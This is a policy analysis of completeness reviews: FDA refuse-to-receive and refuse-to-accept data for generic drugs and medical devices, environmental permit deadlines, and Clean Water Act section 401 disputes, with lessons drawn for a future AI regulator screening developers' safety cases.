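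| Fiscal year | Refusals | Submissions | Refusals as a share of the same year's submissions | Complete response letters | Written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 150 | – | – | 1,251 | – |
| 2014 | 173 | – | – | 1,254 | – |
| 2015 | 236 | 539 | 44% | 1,180 | 1,472 |
| 2016 | 246 | 852 | 29% | 1,725 | – |
| 2017 | 142 | 1,306 | 11% | 1,603 | 2,667 |
| 2018 | 127 | 1,044 | 12% | 2,648 | 2,933 |
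| 2025 | 18 | 600 | 3% | 1,281 | 3,916 |

The 44 percent for 2015 is not a true refusal rate. The FDA received 1,473 applications in 2014, according to *FY 2016 Generic Approvals by FDA* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, and many of the 2015 refusals probably concerned those earlier applications. The table also counts applications refused over unpaid fees. Excluding those, the FDA put its 2015 refusal rate at 14 percent. From 2013 through 2015, it counted 379 refusals for reasons other than unpaid fees, compared with a total of 559 in the table. Unpaid fees presumably explain most of the difference.

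Lachman Consultants' *November 2025 Official OGD Stats Not Good News for ANDA Receipts* (2025) attributes the unusual 2015 figures to a change in the FDA's policy on stability data, which show how long a product keeps its quality on the shelf. The firm overstates the policy's effect by attributing all 236 refusals to it. Some were about fees, and the FDA listed several other common grounds that year, including late or incomplete answers to its questions. But inadequate stability data was the most frequent ground, and the approach of a stricter policy would explain why companies rushed to file in 2014 and then filed so little.

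The 29 percent for 2016 needs the same caution because it also includes refusals for unpaid fees and probably some older filings. The figures are steadier from 2017. Dividing refusals by submissions gives 10.9 percent for that year, the same rate an FDA official presented in April 2026, according to *OGD director touts drop in refuse-to-receive determinations* (Eglovitch, 2026). The official's figures for later years were 12.2 percent for 2018, 5.7 percent for 2019, 4.5 percent for 2023, 3.2 percent for 2024 and 3 percent for 2025.

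*FDA official discusses common deficiencies derailing ANDAs* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports a lower rate for 2018, 8.33 percent, from another FDA official, who may have left out the fee cases. By either figure, the rate more than halved between 2018 and 2025.

The number of refusals fell even faster than the rate because companies submitted fewer applications. At the 2018 rate, the 600 submissions in 2025 would have led to about 73 refusals instead of 18. Refusals have stayed rare since then. In the last three months of 2025, the FDA received 142 applications and refused four, according to its *Generic Drugs Program Monthly and Quarterly Activities Report*. In July 2026, it received 36 and refused one, according to Lachman Consultants' *OGD Releases Official July 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026).

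### Why the refusals fell

Lachman Consultants concluded in 2018 that refusals rose while the FDA tightened its requirements, then fell because the industry "learned quickly." This explanation fits the turning point between 2016 and 2017, when submissions rose by half but refusals fell by about 40 percent.

Companies also began to send the FDA many more written questions, 3,916 in 2025 compared with 1,472 in 2015, although the number of submissions was similar in the two years. According to Lachman Consultants' *Official May 2026 ANDA Approvals, Receipts and Other Metrics* (2026), applicants are afraid to guess at a requirement and prefer to ask when a wrong guess could lead to a refusal or an unexpected complete response letter. In this way, a screen can improve applications without refusing many of them. But companies may also be asking more because they find the rules confusing, as Lachman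 Consultants suggested when the 2025 total came out.

The FDA credits both clearer standards and better work by applicants. In 2022 its official cited more transparency with industry, better filing practices and more communication. The guidance on refusals, which the agency revised in December 2016, explains which defects count as major. By September 2025 the FDA had also published 2,288 guidances on individual products, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress, Generic Drug User Fee Amendments, FY 2025*. Each describes the studies the agency recommends for a generic version of a particular drug.

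Clearer standards and learning are hard to separate, because applicants can learn a rule only after someone has explained it. For example, the FDA official in 2022 reduced much of "inadequate stability data", which sounds like a scientific judgment, to numbers: at least three test batches, made from two lots of the active ingredient, with at least six months of data at three points in time. A company can then check its own data against these numbers before it files. An AI regulator could also put numbers on some of its requirements, such as how many independent teams must try to defeat a safeguard and for how long.

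Refusals may also have fallen because staff began accepting weak applications for review and raising the same objections months later. Complete response letters offer some evidence, because they should have increased as refusals fell if the FDA had only delayed its objections. In 2018 letters did increase, by 1,045, but refusals fell by only 15, so something else must explain nearly all of the increase. By 2025 both had fallen, to 1,281 letters and 18 refusals. The FDA sent about 2.5 letters per application submitted in 2018 and 2.1 in 2025.

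These totals rule out a wholesale shift, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. The FDA refused only 246 applications in the peak year, but it sends well over a thousand complete response letters every year. Many letters concern applications from earlier years, and one application can receive several. If staff had let through 50 applications in 2025 that they would have refused in 2018, the extra letters would be indistinguishable from normal year-to-year variation.

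Staff may also be resolving more gaps in applications during the review. They sent 5,352 information requests in 2025, up from 4,298 in 2024, though these include requests about changes to drugs already on the market. A better test would be to follow every application from a single year and count how many first complete response letters cited a defect listed as major in the refusal guidance. The FDA's published totals are not detailed enough for that.

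The mix of applicants may have changed too. Companies submitted less than half as many applications in 2025 as in 2017. If the companies that stopped applying were mostly inexperienced or had weak products, refusals would have fallen even if nobody had learned anything.

On balance, learning under clearer rules best explains the fall in refusals, because they dropped most sharply while submissions were rising and there was no matching surge in later rejections. However, applicants may have learned fairly narrow lessons. Companies had become very good at getting applications through the completeness review, but most of the generics that the FDA fully approved in 2025 still had problems that only a full review would find. Only 137 of the 689 (19.9 percent) won approval in their first round of review. The agency sent seven complete response letters for every refusal in 2016 and about 71 in 2025.

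Refusals can also make an agency's performance figures look better, because refusing an application can count as meeting a deadline. For fiscal year 2016, the FDA promised to act on 75 percent of new generic applications within 15 months, and FDA's *FY 2016 GDUFA Performance Report* counts a refusal as an action. If the company resubmits, the application counts toward the goal for the year in which the FDA receives the new version.

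The U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Generic Drug User Fees* (2017) reports that the first round of review shortened from 28 months for applications submitted in 2012 to about 14 months for those submitted in 2015. These figures exclude refused applications, so they fairly measure how fast the FDA reviews what it accepts but omit the time that a refused company loses. An AI regulator should report refusals separately from decisions on the merits and measure the time from first submission to final decision.

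### Refusals that the FDA took back

After the generic drug fee program began, companies complained that different FDA staff made different decisions on similar applications. Pink Sheet's *ANDA Refuse-to-Receive Challenges Become More Common* reports that the FDA was rescinding refusals "at a relatively high rate" and that an official at Teva, a large generic drug maker, called for more consistency. The inconsistency may also have slowed the FDA, since staff had to handle challenges as well as applications.

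A rescinded refusal is better evidence of error than anything in Chahal and colleagues' study, because the agency itself has changed its mind. Rescissions are still an imperfect measure, because companies challenge only some refusals, and a company racing to be first has more reason to fight than one that could simply resubmit. The FDA's activity reports list refusals but not reversals, so outsiders can't calculate the share of refusals that the agency later judged wrong. A regulator could easily publish that share, which would give early warning if its screen became arbitrary.

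Generic companies depend on these challenges because they cannot file over protest. They can ask the FDA to reconsider a refusal, but only once at the level of the division that made the decision, according to Mondaq's *Your Rights if FDA Agreed to Your Proposed Q1/Q2 ANDA Formulation*, a legal commentary. It describes a hypothetical company that asks the FDA whether its formula matches the brand-name drug closely enough, hears that it does, develops the product, pays the fee and then receives a refusal. The example illustrates that prior advice offers little protection if the staff who screen applications do not feel bound by it.

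Generic versions of some products, such as certain injectable drugs and eye drops, must contain the same inactive ingredients as the original in the same amounts. The FDA used to tell companies only whether a proposed formula met this standard, so a company whose formula failed had to guess what to change. A law enacted in February 2026 requires the agency to name the ingredient that does not match and say how far off it is (Kozak, 2026, *Working Together to Increase Access to Generic Drugs*). The law came too late to have caused the earlier fall in refusals, but it should prevent some future refusals.

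Complaints have continued even though refusals are now rare. Lachman Consultants' *More from AAM's GRx-Biosims Meeting* (2025) calls it "a bit draconian" to refuse an application when the only defect is in the FDA's application form, which the company could correct in a day or two. The rule behind such refusals dates from the early 1990s, when companies filed on paper and corrections took days or weeks. Under the 2016 guidance, a missing or unsigned form is a major defect, so the company does not get the seven days allowed for fixing up to nine minor defects.

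## Checklists and templates: acceptance review of medical devices

FDA drug reviewers have to judge how serious a gap is before they refuse an application. The agency's device center has tried to remove that judgment from the first check. It began with a checklist that covers only whether each item is present, and later adopted an electronic form that companies must complete before they can submit it through the center's online portal. The center receives thousands of submissions a year, so its records are good evidence of how well such a check works.

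Most of these submissions are 510(k)s, in which a company argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the predicate). The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the company has to show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions. A checklist is easier to write for a 510(k) than for a safety case because the company and the reviewer know in advance what the comparison has to cover.

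### The 15-day check

Under FDA's 2022 policy, a lead reviewer has 15 calendar days to do the acceptance review, which is the device center's name for a completeness review. A supervisor must agree with the result. The same lead reviewer then conducts the substantive review, according to FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*.

The reviewer first checks whether the product is a device, whether the submission was sent to the right center, and whether a 510(k) is the right route. The reviewer then works through a checklist, which has a separate version for each of the three types of 510(k). The submission must include proposed labels and instructions, a description of the device, a comparison with the predicate, and full reports of any performance tests. The company must also state whether certain subjects apply. For example, it must say whether any part of the device touches the patient's tissue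 and, if so, include an assessment of whether the materials could be toxic.

The reviewer marks each item "yes," "no" or "not applicable." A single "no" is generally enough for a refusal to accept, although staff can waive an item they don't need or ask the company to send it within the 15 days. A missing table of contents does not count against the company unless the file is so disorganized that the reviewer can't find the evidence.

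A "yes" requires very little. If a company includes its full test reports, the reviewer answers "yes" even if they can already see that one result is too weak to support the claim. The reviewer leaves that problem for the substantive review.

If a company leaves something out and gives a reason, the reviewer likewise marks the item as present, however poor the reason is. The FDA's drug manual tells staff to weigh the merits of such explanations, which draws them into substantive review. The device rule avoids that problem, and two reviewers should nearly always agree on whether an explanation is there. The drawback is that a company can get past an item with one unconvincing sentence, but this is probably acceptable for safety cases, which consist largely of explanation.

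The device center also requires a company to list its previous submissions for the same device and show where it addressed the FDA's feedback. Reviewers don't judge how well it addressed the feedback until the substantive review. In the drug program, by contrast, ignoring earlier advice can itself be grounds for refusal.

After a refusal, the company receives the completed checklist and has 180 days to supply what is missing. It keeps the same file number, pays no new fee and usually sends only the missing items. The review clock starts when the FDA receives the version it eventually accepts. For example, if a company files on March 1, receives a refusal and completes the file with the missing report on June 1, the clock starts on June 1.

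If the FDA misses the 15-day deadline, the submission moves into substantive review automatically, and the review clock runs from the day the agency received it. (Some environmental statutes contain a similar default.) Reviewers can still ask for anything missing from the submission. The FDA missed the deadline for the first check on only 40 of the 3,966 submissions from fiscal year 2025.

### A rough first year

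The FDA had used checklists for 510(k)s since the early 1990s, but they dealt mostly with administrative items. As a result, the agency accepted many inadequate submissions, and its staff spent a lot of time writing long letters asking for what was missing. The FDA replaced the checklists with much more detailed ones on December 31, 2012.

*Industry, FDA Start To Settle Into 510(k) Refuse-To-Accept Program*, an article in the trade publication Medtech Insight, reports that the FDA turned away almost 60 percent of 510(k)s at least once in fiscal year 2013. Companies complained that the agency was going too far. The final checklists came out three months into the fiscal year, so many companies had probably prepared their submissions without them. When most applicants fail a completeness review, they most likely don't yet know what it requires.

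Some in the industry had also objected to the checklists' content. Medtech Insight's *Industry Says FDA’s “Refuse To Accept” 510(k) Guidance Is Too Subjective* reports that companies generally supported the draft, but some stakeholders thought parts of it were subjective and strayed into substantive review. The FDA later revised the policy, partly to "enhance the consistency" of its decisions, according to RAPS's *FDA Updates Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s*. That goal suggests that staff had applied the checklists unevenly, though not necessarily because of the criteria themselves.

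The refusal rate soon began to fall. A new AI regulator could avoid much of this trouble with a trial period in which staff complete the checklist and send it to the developer but do not refuse any submissions. The trial would also show which items staff interpret differently.

### A form that checks itself

Since October 1, 2023, companies have had to file nearly all 510(k)s through eSTAR, an interactive PDF form that the FDA had been testing since 2020. The questions that appear depend on the company's earlier answers. For example, a company that indicates that it relies on clinical tests is prompted for the test documents and any related financial disclosures. The questions match the templates that reviewers use internally.

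The eSTAR form displays "eSTAR INCOMPLETE" until the company has filled in everything required, and the FDA's online portal does not accept incomplete forms, according to FDA's *eSTAR Program*. Many omissions that would once have led to a refusal therefore never reach the agency. The FDA dropped the old acceptance review for these submissions.

Software can confirm that a company attached a file, but not that it attached the right one or answered truthfully, so FDA staff do a "technical screening" within 15 days. Under FDA's *Electronic Submission Template for Medical Device 510(k) Submissions* (2023), they check that the answers accurately describe the device and that each request for a document has at least one relevant attachment. A wrong answer can hide later questions. For example, a company that wrongly says no part of its device touches tissue may never see the questions about toxicity.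 If a submission fails the screening, the FDA puts it on hold, and the company has 180 days to send a complete replacement.

A form that branches in this way would suit safety cases better than a fixed list. The developer could select the argument it is making and then supply the evidence requested for that argument. But the FDA built eSTAR after years of screening 510(k)s with checklists, so it knew what reviewers needed. A new agency would have to guess at many of the questions and revise them often.

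If the FDA revises its form after acknowledging a submission, the company keeps using the version it started with, even when it answers later requests. AI evaluation methods change quickly, so a similar rule would stop a developer's file from becoming incomplete while it waits for review.

### What happened to the refusal rate

The FDA reports quarterly to the industry on how well it is meeting its performance goals for device reviews. The table gives its figures as of June 30, 2026. The refusals include submissions that failed the old checklist and those that failed technical screening.

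| Fiscal year | 510(k)s that completed a first check | Turned away at the first check | Share | Average review cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,806 | 781 | 20.5% | 1.67 |
| 2024 | 3,501 | 189 | 5.4% | 1.69 |
| 2025 | 3,905 | 281 | 7.2% | 1.69 |
| 2026 (nine months) | 2,562 | 222 | 8.7% | – |

The 2013 figure can be compared with these because a submission can't receive a second refusal without a first. So the rate fell from almost 60 percent to about 20 percent while staff used checklists, and then to about 5 percent in the first year of mandatory eSTAR.

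The second drop is hard to interpret because the test changed along with the form. Technical screening is less demanding than the old checklist was, so staff would have turned away fewer submissions even if companies had learned nothing. But if unreviewable files had been getting through, the substantive reviews should have become harder, and they barely changed. Reviewers spent an average of 75 days on submissions from both 2023 and 2024, and about 95 percent of their decisions in both years favored the company. The FDA's totals don't show whether eSTAR made submissions more complete or many of the gaps that the old checklist caught had never mattered much.

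The rate has risen slowly since 2024. Companies may be filling in the form less carefully, or staff may be screening more strictly. The 2026 figure could still change, because 173 submissions were waiting for a first check when the FDA counted.

The FDA later accepted 659 (84 percent) of the 781 device submissions it turned away in fiscal year 2023. Drug companies resubmitted only about half of the applications that the FDA refused to file from 2008 through 2017. A refused drug application may lack an entire study, whereas a device company often has to add a document or a sentence, so a mistaken refusal does less damage for devices.

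Refusal rates differed between FDA offices even with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. In fiscal year 2023, the office that handles eye, dental, breathing, and ear, nose and throat devices turned away 44 percent of 510(k)s at the first check. The office for diagnostic tests on samples such as blood turned away 14 percent, according to FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2025). The next year, when eSTAR became mandatory, the gap narrowed as the rates fell to 10 percent and 5 percent. By fiscal year 2026, the first office's rate had risen again to 16 percent.

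One office may receive more submissions from inexperienced companies, or its staff may read the same words more strictly. An agency could find out which by having two teams screen the same sample of files without seeing each other's answers. This would be little work for an AI regulator with few applicants, and would warn it early if its staff treated similar companies differently.

### Two checks for high-risk devices

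High-risk devices need a premarket approval application (PMA), in which the company has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. PMAs go through two checks before substantive review. FDAnews' *CDRH Updates Guidance on Refuse-To-Accept Policies for 510(k)s, PMAs* reports that the first is a 15-day acceptance check with its own checklist, much like the one for 510(k)s. If the application fails, the FDA issues a refusal to accept. The FDA then has 45 days from receiving a complete application to decide whether to file it, according to RegDesk's *What is the FDA new policies “Refuse to Accept” Policy/Acceptance Review Process?*, a guide from a regulatory services company. A rejection at this stage is called a refusal to file.

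The figures in this table come from FDA and run through September 30, 2025. They also cover requests for major changes to approved devices.

| Fiscal year | Not accepted at the first check | Not filed at the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 of 73 (12.33%) | 2 of 72 (2.78%) |
| 2024 | 6 of 69 (8.70%) | 2 of 68 (2.94%) |
| 2025 | 5 of 80 (6.25%) | 1 of 77 (1.30%) |

The numbers in the first column are too small to show that the apparent steady improvement is real. The office for eye, dental and breathing devices accounted for six of the nine refusals in 2023 and only one of the six in 2024. Outside that office, the refusal rate rose from about 5 percent to 8 percent.

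The 2025 figures were also incomplete, because eight applications were still waiting for the first check and three for the second. FDA put that year's failure rate at the first check at 3.92 percent in August 2025, but the rate had risen to 6.25 percent by the end of September and 6.90 percent by June 2026. For the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, FDA reports that 6.56 percent of applications failed the first check and 1.75 percent failed the second.

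The second check stopped only five applications in three years, and the FDA later filed the two from 2023. Reviewers find far more problems during the full review, when they judged 14 of the 2023 applications "not approvable" at some point. The second check may still deter companies from submitting weak applications, which these counts don't measure. But an agency that expects only a handful of safety cases a year would have trouble using this record to justify two separate checks.

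### Agency time and total time

An acceptance check also affects how fast an agency appears to work. The FDA aims to decide 95 percent of 510(k)s within 90 "FDA days." These are calendar days, but the count starts only when the agency receives an acceptable submission, and it pauses whenever the agency puts the review on hold to ask the company for more information. A company can therefore wait more than 90 calendar days for a decision that still meets the goal.

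| Date in 2026 | Event | FDA days so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The company files a 510(k) | 0 |
| March 17 | Staff put it on hold after technical screening | 0 |
| May 1 | The company sends a replacement, which passes | 0 |
| June 30 | The reviewer asks for more information and stops the clock | 60 |
| October 28 | The company answers, and the clock restarts | 60 |
| November 27 | The FDA clears the device | 90 |

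The FDA has met its goal, and the company has waited 270 days.

High-risk devices showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The FDA aims to decide 90 percent of applications that do not go to an outside advisory panel within 180 FDA days. It met that goal for 99 percent of applications from fiscal year 2023 and 97 percent from fiscal year 2024. Average agency time rose only from 169 days to 171, but average total time rose from 298 days to 320, almost entirely because applications spent 20 more days on hold. The averages for the two years cover only 69 and 63 decisions, so a few slow cases could account for much of the increase.

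Companies and the FDA share responsibility for the time on hold. A company may take months to run a test that it should have run before filing, or a reviewer may ask for more than the decision requires. The FDA's agreement with the industry therefore includes a "shared outcome" goal for the average total time on high-risk devices, measured over three years and excluding the fastest and slowest 5 percent of cases. For fiscal year 2023 the average was 306 days, which missed the shared goal of 290 even though the FDA met its own deadline. The goal has since dropped to 285 days. In July 2026 the FDA released a draft of the next agreement, which repeats many of the current goals, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication.

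Average total time can be misleadingly low before all of a year's cases are decided, because the quick ones finish first. At the end of 2023, FDA reported an average of 223 days for that fiscal year's high-risk applications, with about half still undecided. The average rose to 298 days once FDA had decided them all. The 240-day average for fiscal year 2025 is not yet evidence of faster reviews, because 13 of the 86 applications were still pending in June 2026.

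The total also depends on when counting starts. In the hypothetical case, counting from the day the FDA received the acceptable version would give 210 days, leaving out the 60 days between the company's first filing and its replacement.

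## Deadlines and default outcomes in environmental permitting

The FDA's device center rarely misses its 15-day deadline, so few companies find out what happens when it does. In environmental permitting, some applications have waited more than a decade for a decision, so what happens when an agency doesn't respond can matter a great deal. In some programs, the application is then treated as complete. In others, the applicant keeps waiting, or a higher authority can step in. Under the Clean Water Act, a state that takes too long loses its say over the project.

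### Air permits and the application shield

Power plants, refineries and other large sources of air pollution need an operating permit under the Clean Air Act. State agencies issue most of these permits through programs that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves. eCFR's *Permit applications*, which sets out the federal rules for those programs, requires a company to report what its plant emits, show the calculations, list the legal requirements that apply and describe how it will meet them. The company must also explain any exemption it wants. A company official must certify that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe the application is true, accurate and complete.

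If the state does not ask for more information or tell the company that something is missing within 60 days, the law deems the application complete. The rules also require a complete application to contain everything on the federal list, so a nearly empty one might not count as complete even if the state misses the deadline.

Completeness matters to the company because of the "application shield." Under eCFR's *Permit issuance, renewal, reopenings, and revisions*, a company that has filed a timely and complete application may run its plant without a permit until the state makes a final decision. A renewal application is timely if it is filed at least six months before the old permit expires, although a state can require filing up to 18 months ahead.

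Suppose a refinery's permit expires on December 31, 2027, and the state receives the renewal application on June 1 of that year. The state does not respond, so the application counts as complete from July 31. The state has 18 months from June 1, until December 1, 2028, to decide. The refinery can therefore operate lawfully for eleven months after its permit expires, even if the state meets that deadline.

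The shield has conditions. The state can ask for more information in writing and set a reasonable deadline. If it asks the refinery in March 2028 for missing emissions data by April 15, and the company misses that date, the shield ends and the refinery is operating illegally. The company must also correct any error or omission in its application as soon as it learns of it. These conditions make it risky to file a sparse application just to get the shield, as long as the agency eventually reviews it. They also mean that the state loses fairly little when an application is deemed complete. It can no longer turn the application away at the start, but it can still get the information it needs.

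The rules are looser for the agency. Any request for more information within the first 60 days stops the application from becoming complete by default, so an agency with a backlog could send a routine question on day 59. The rules do not set a deadline for the agency to check the answer or limit how many times it may ask. Each later request also gives the company another deadline to meet to keep its shield.

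An applicant does not get the permit itself just because the agency fails to act. The Code of Federal Regulations prohibits states from letting a permit take effect by default before the EPA and affected states have had a chance to review it, and the EPA has 45 days to object. The shield also doesn't replace the separate permit a company needs before it starts building a new plant.

An AI licensing law would have to deal with models that people were already using when it took effect. A shield could let developers keep offering those models while officials worked through the first applications. Unreleased models would have less need of a shield, since a delay would not interrupt anyone's use.

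### California's closed list

California's Permit Streamlining Act does more to restrain the agency. It covers applications, usually made to a city or county, for development projects such as apartment buildings. Section 65940 of the state's Government Code requires each agency to compile a list of what an applicant must submit, and the agency can't call an application incomplete because it lacks something that isn't on the list.

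Under *California Government Code § 65943*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, an agency has 30 calendar days after receiving an application to decide in writing whether it is complete, and must send the applicant its decision immediately. If the application is incomplete, the agency must list every missing item in its decision. When the applicant resubmits, the agency gets another 30 days, but it may not add items to that list. If it misses either deadline, the application counts as complete.

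For example, suppose a city's list requires a site plan, building drawings and a tree survey, and a builder leaves out the survey. The city writes to the builder on day 25 and receives the survey a month later. It can now check whether the survey is there, but it can't call the application incomplete because the drawings lack measurements, which were on the list but which the city overlooked, or because it would like a traffic study, which was never on the list.

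If the city still considers the application incomplete, the builder can appeal, usually to the city council or planning commission. The city must decide the appeal within 60 calendar days, or the application automatically becomes complete, according to the California Department of Housing and Community Development's *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026).

The department also writes to cities that misapply the law. In June 2024 it told Beverly Hills that a city can't call a project incomplete for lacking an application to change the general plan or zoning, unless the city's checklist asks for one. A month later it told Gilroy to separate missing items from "inconsistency items," which are conflicts between a project and planning rules. This resembles the FDA's distinction between filing issues and review issues. Whether a building is too tall for its site is a question about the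 merits, and a city that lists it as a missing item can delay the project without deciding it. The letters show that cities have confused missing items with inconsistencies, but they don't show how often this happens.

A closed list works best when the agency can predict what it will need. Even cities, which have seen thousands of building projects, will sometimes receive one that raises a question the list doesn't cover, so the law lets the agency ask the applicant to clarify or supplement its information during the full review. The applicant may still have to do extra work, but the request doesn't delay the start of the review.

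California's legislature has recently extended and tightened the law's deadlines. Its *Assembly Bill No. 130* (2025) amended the sections on lists and completeness, among others. According to the lawyers Ashe, Brundy and colleagues (2025), it also requires agencies to decide within 60 days on "ministerial" projects, which officials must approve if they meet fixed standards. Another 2025 law shortened the time certain other agencies have to act on housing projects. Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *Public Law Update* (2026) gives the example of a regional water district that must approve a connection after the city has approved the building.

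Strict deadlines can also cut short a challenge by a project's opponents. In Santa Barbara, the planning commission was considering an appeal of a new house's design approval. Three days before the next hearing, in January 2025, the city attorney declared that the city had violated the Permit Streamlining Act and a limit of five hearings, and that the project was "deemed complete by operation of law." This ended the appeal, according to a case summary from the Santa Barbara Superior Court. The people who sued over the decision dispute the city attorney's findings. If the city attorney was right, the city's own delay deprived the opponents of that hearing.

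### When the year begins for water certification

A regulator's failure to act in time has a more drastic effect under section 401 of the Clean Water Act. A company that needs a federal license for a project that may discharge into US waters, such as a hydroelectric dam, must first ask the state to certify that the discharge will meet water quality requirements. The state can refuse, which blocks the license, or attach conditions that become part of it. Some Tribes have the same power. The state must act within a reasonable time, and no later than one year after receiving the request. If it does not, it waives its authority, and the federal agency can license the project without the certification.

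States and companies have fought over when the one-year review period begins, because so much depends on that date. New York argued that it began only when state staff considered an application complete. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2018, according to EPA's proposed rule *Updating the Water Quality Certification Regulations* (2026). The court held that the period begins when the state receives the request, because otherwise states could keep asking for supplemental information indefinitely. A state therefore can't postpone its deadline by declaring an application incomplete under its own standard.

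A year may not be long enough for a state to decide whether to certify a dam. Judge Harry Edwards (2025), in *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, explained that a dam's license lasts 30 to 50 years, so the environmental data are often decades old when it comes up for renewal. New studies, such as tests of whether fish can pass the dam safely, can take more than a year. If the results aren't ready in time, the state has to either certify the dam without them or lose its authority.

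### Withdrawing and resubmitting

For several decades, states and companies avoided this choice by restarting the one-year review period. The company withdrew its request shortly before the period ended and resubmitted it, and the state treated it as a new request.

The most extreme example of this practice was on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. The license for a series of dams there expired in 2006. Their owner, PacifiCorp, kept running them on annual interim licenses, although the dams did not meet modern environmental standards. Every year for more than a decade, it sent the states a one-page letter withdrawing its certification request and resubmitting the same one. In a 2010 agreement with the two states and other parties, PacifiCorp committed to continue doing this while the parties arranged to remove some of the dams.

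The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream, was not part of the agreement. It asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses dams, to declare that the states had waived their authority. FERC refused, and the Tribe challenged the refusal in court. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the Tribe. It held that the yearly letters were not new requests, so the original deadline had passed long ago. The record also indicated that PacifiCorp's request had been complete and ready for review for more than a decade, so missing information could not explain the delay.

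The decision also gives a rough measure of the backlog. When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 license applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, and four of those had been pending for more than ten years. FERC told the court that states commonly used section 401 to hold federal licensing hostage. The figures alone don't support that claim, because they don't show how many of the 27 applications were incomplete or how many applicants were content to wait.

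Some applicants have good reason to accept delay. As Edwards pointed out, the owner of an existing dam can keep operating under its old license while the state considers the renewal. A new certificate may bring stricter conditions, so the owner may prefer to delay it indefinitely.

The village of Morrisville, Vermont, benefited from two extensions of the state's deadline for certifying its hydroelectric project, then argued that Vermont had waived its authority by allowing them. The village applied in January 2014, and Vermont asked for more information. The two sides negotiated for months over how much water the village should leave in the river. Morrisville restarted the clock by withdrawing and resubmitting its request in November 2014 and again in September 2015. Vermont agreed to the second extension reluctantly and refused to go beyond December. In 2016 it issued a certificate with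 conditions that the village disliked. Morrisville raised the waiver argument after challenging the conditions in the state courts and losing.

The court rejected this because the village had acted on its own initiative, to gain time for a better deal. A state loses its authority if it arranges with the applicant to delay, but not if the applicant withdraws for its own reasons. This rule is fair, but it makes the result depend on who suggested the withdrawal, which people do not always write down. Morrisville had internal correspondence about a suggestion from state officials, but the court still found that the village had acted in its own interest.

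In other cases, states tried to control the date of receipt. California explicitly asked one water agency to withdraw and resubmit its application over a five-year period, and New York asked an applicant to agree to a different date. In both cases FERC found that the state had waived its authority.

Each side accuses the other of abuse. In a brief to the Supreme Court, PacifiCorp wrote that some states require companies to resubmit identical applications "year after year," although it had signed the Klamath agreement. A brief published by the advocacy group Public Citizen in a later case warned that applicants could "game the system" if courts found waiver too easily. An applicant could, for instance, withdraw a request to gain time and later claim that the state had missed the deadline. Each brief argues for one party, but the Klamath and Morrisville records partly support both. When a deadline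 is too short for the work and the penalty for missing it is severe, both sides have a reason to manipulate the starting date.

### The new federal list

On December 2, 2026, the EPA announced another change to the rules (EPA, 2026). States and Tribes may no longer ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit, and one federal checklist will apply to every certification request. The clock will start when the state receives a request that is complete under that checklist. The rule takes effect on February 2, 2027, according to ECOticias' *Some states and Tribes opposed it* (2026). The rule also limits the state's review to the discharge itself, whereas states could previously consider the project's wider effects on water quality.

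EPA's *Clean Water Act Section 401 Water Quality Certification Improvement Rule* (2023), which remains in force until February, lets states and Tribes add their own items to the federal list. Industry groups complained that this made it hard to know when the review period had started. Some states replied that it gave them the information they needed and saved time later.

Under the short list that EPA proposed in January, a company would send a copy of its federal application and any readily available water quality material it had used to prepare the application. It would also send a description of the discharges, their location, a map or diagram, a description of current site conditions, and, unless the state had waived the step, proof that it had requested a prior meeting with the state. The clock would not start if any applicable item was missing.

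In defending the list, the EPA distinguished the information a state needs to begin its review from the information it needs to reach a decision. The list covers only the first, and the state can ask for the rest while the clock runs. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer's argument and main test results before starting the clock, and leave detailed questions about the tests for the full review.

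However, a short list rewards companies that have done little work. "Readily available" covers only material that the applicant already has or can easily get, so a company that has never studied the fish in a river has nothing to send about them. Its request is still complete, and the state has at most a year to obtain a study that might take two. If the state and the federal agency can't agree on a period, the state gets only six months.

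If the information does not arrive, the state can refuse certification "without prejudice," which lets the company apply again. Courts accept this as a decision, so it prevents a waiver. In practice it works much like a threshold refusal, but at the end of the review period instead of the beginning. It could also let the old practice continue, because a company may well withdraw without being asked if a state official tells it that a denial is coming.

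It is hard to say how much of the problem the new rule will solve. The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, accused some states of having "weaponized" certification to block or delay projects for reasons unrelated to water. Outright refusals are rare. Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration limits states’ authority to block pipeline construction* (2026) cites a *New York Times* figure that states and Tribes sign off on 95 percent of the permits the Army Corps of Engineers approves. But that figure does not measure delay or the cost of the conditions states attach. The California State Water Resources Control Board (2026), which opposed the proposal, said it would rely on state law to protect its waters where it could, at extra cost to the state and the companies it regulates.

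The new rule may not last, and opponents will probably sue over it. In 2020, the first Trump administration set a federal list of what an applicant must file to start the one-year limit and banned requests to withdraw. The Biden administration let states add items and dropped the ban in 2023, and the second Trump administration has reversed both changes. Congress has not changed the one-year limit during this time, but each administration has changed the filing requirements.

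### Who pays for an agency's delay

The table compares three possible outcomes when an agency misses its deadline to check an application.

| Default | Example | Who bears the cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The application counts as complete | State air permits; development projects in California | Mainly the agency, which has to review whatever it received; the public too, if nobody finds the gaps later |
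| The application stays incomplete | Several kinds of permit that the EPA issues itself | The applicant, unless it can keep operating while it waits |
| A higher authority may take over | Stalled renewals of state air permits | The applicant or the plant's neighbors until the higher authority acts, and then that authority's staff |

The second default applies to the EPA's own permits for hazardous waste sites, injection wells and some other facilities. Under the rule in J. J. Keller's *Application for a permit*, officials "should" check an application within 30 days for a new facility, or 60 days for most existing ones, and then tell the applicant what is missing. If they take longer, the application is not automatically treated as complete, and the applicant has to keep waiting.

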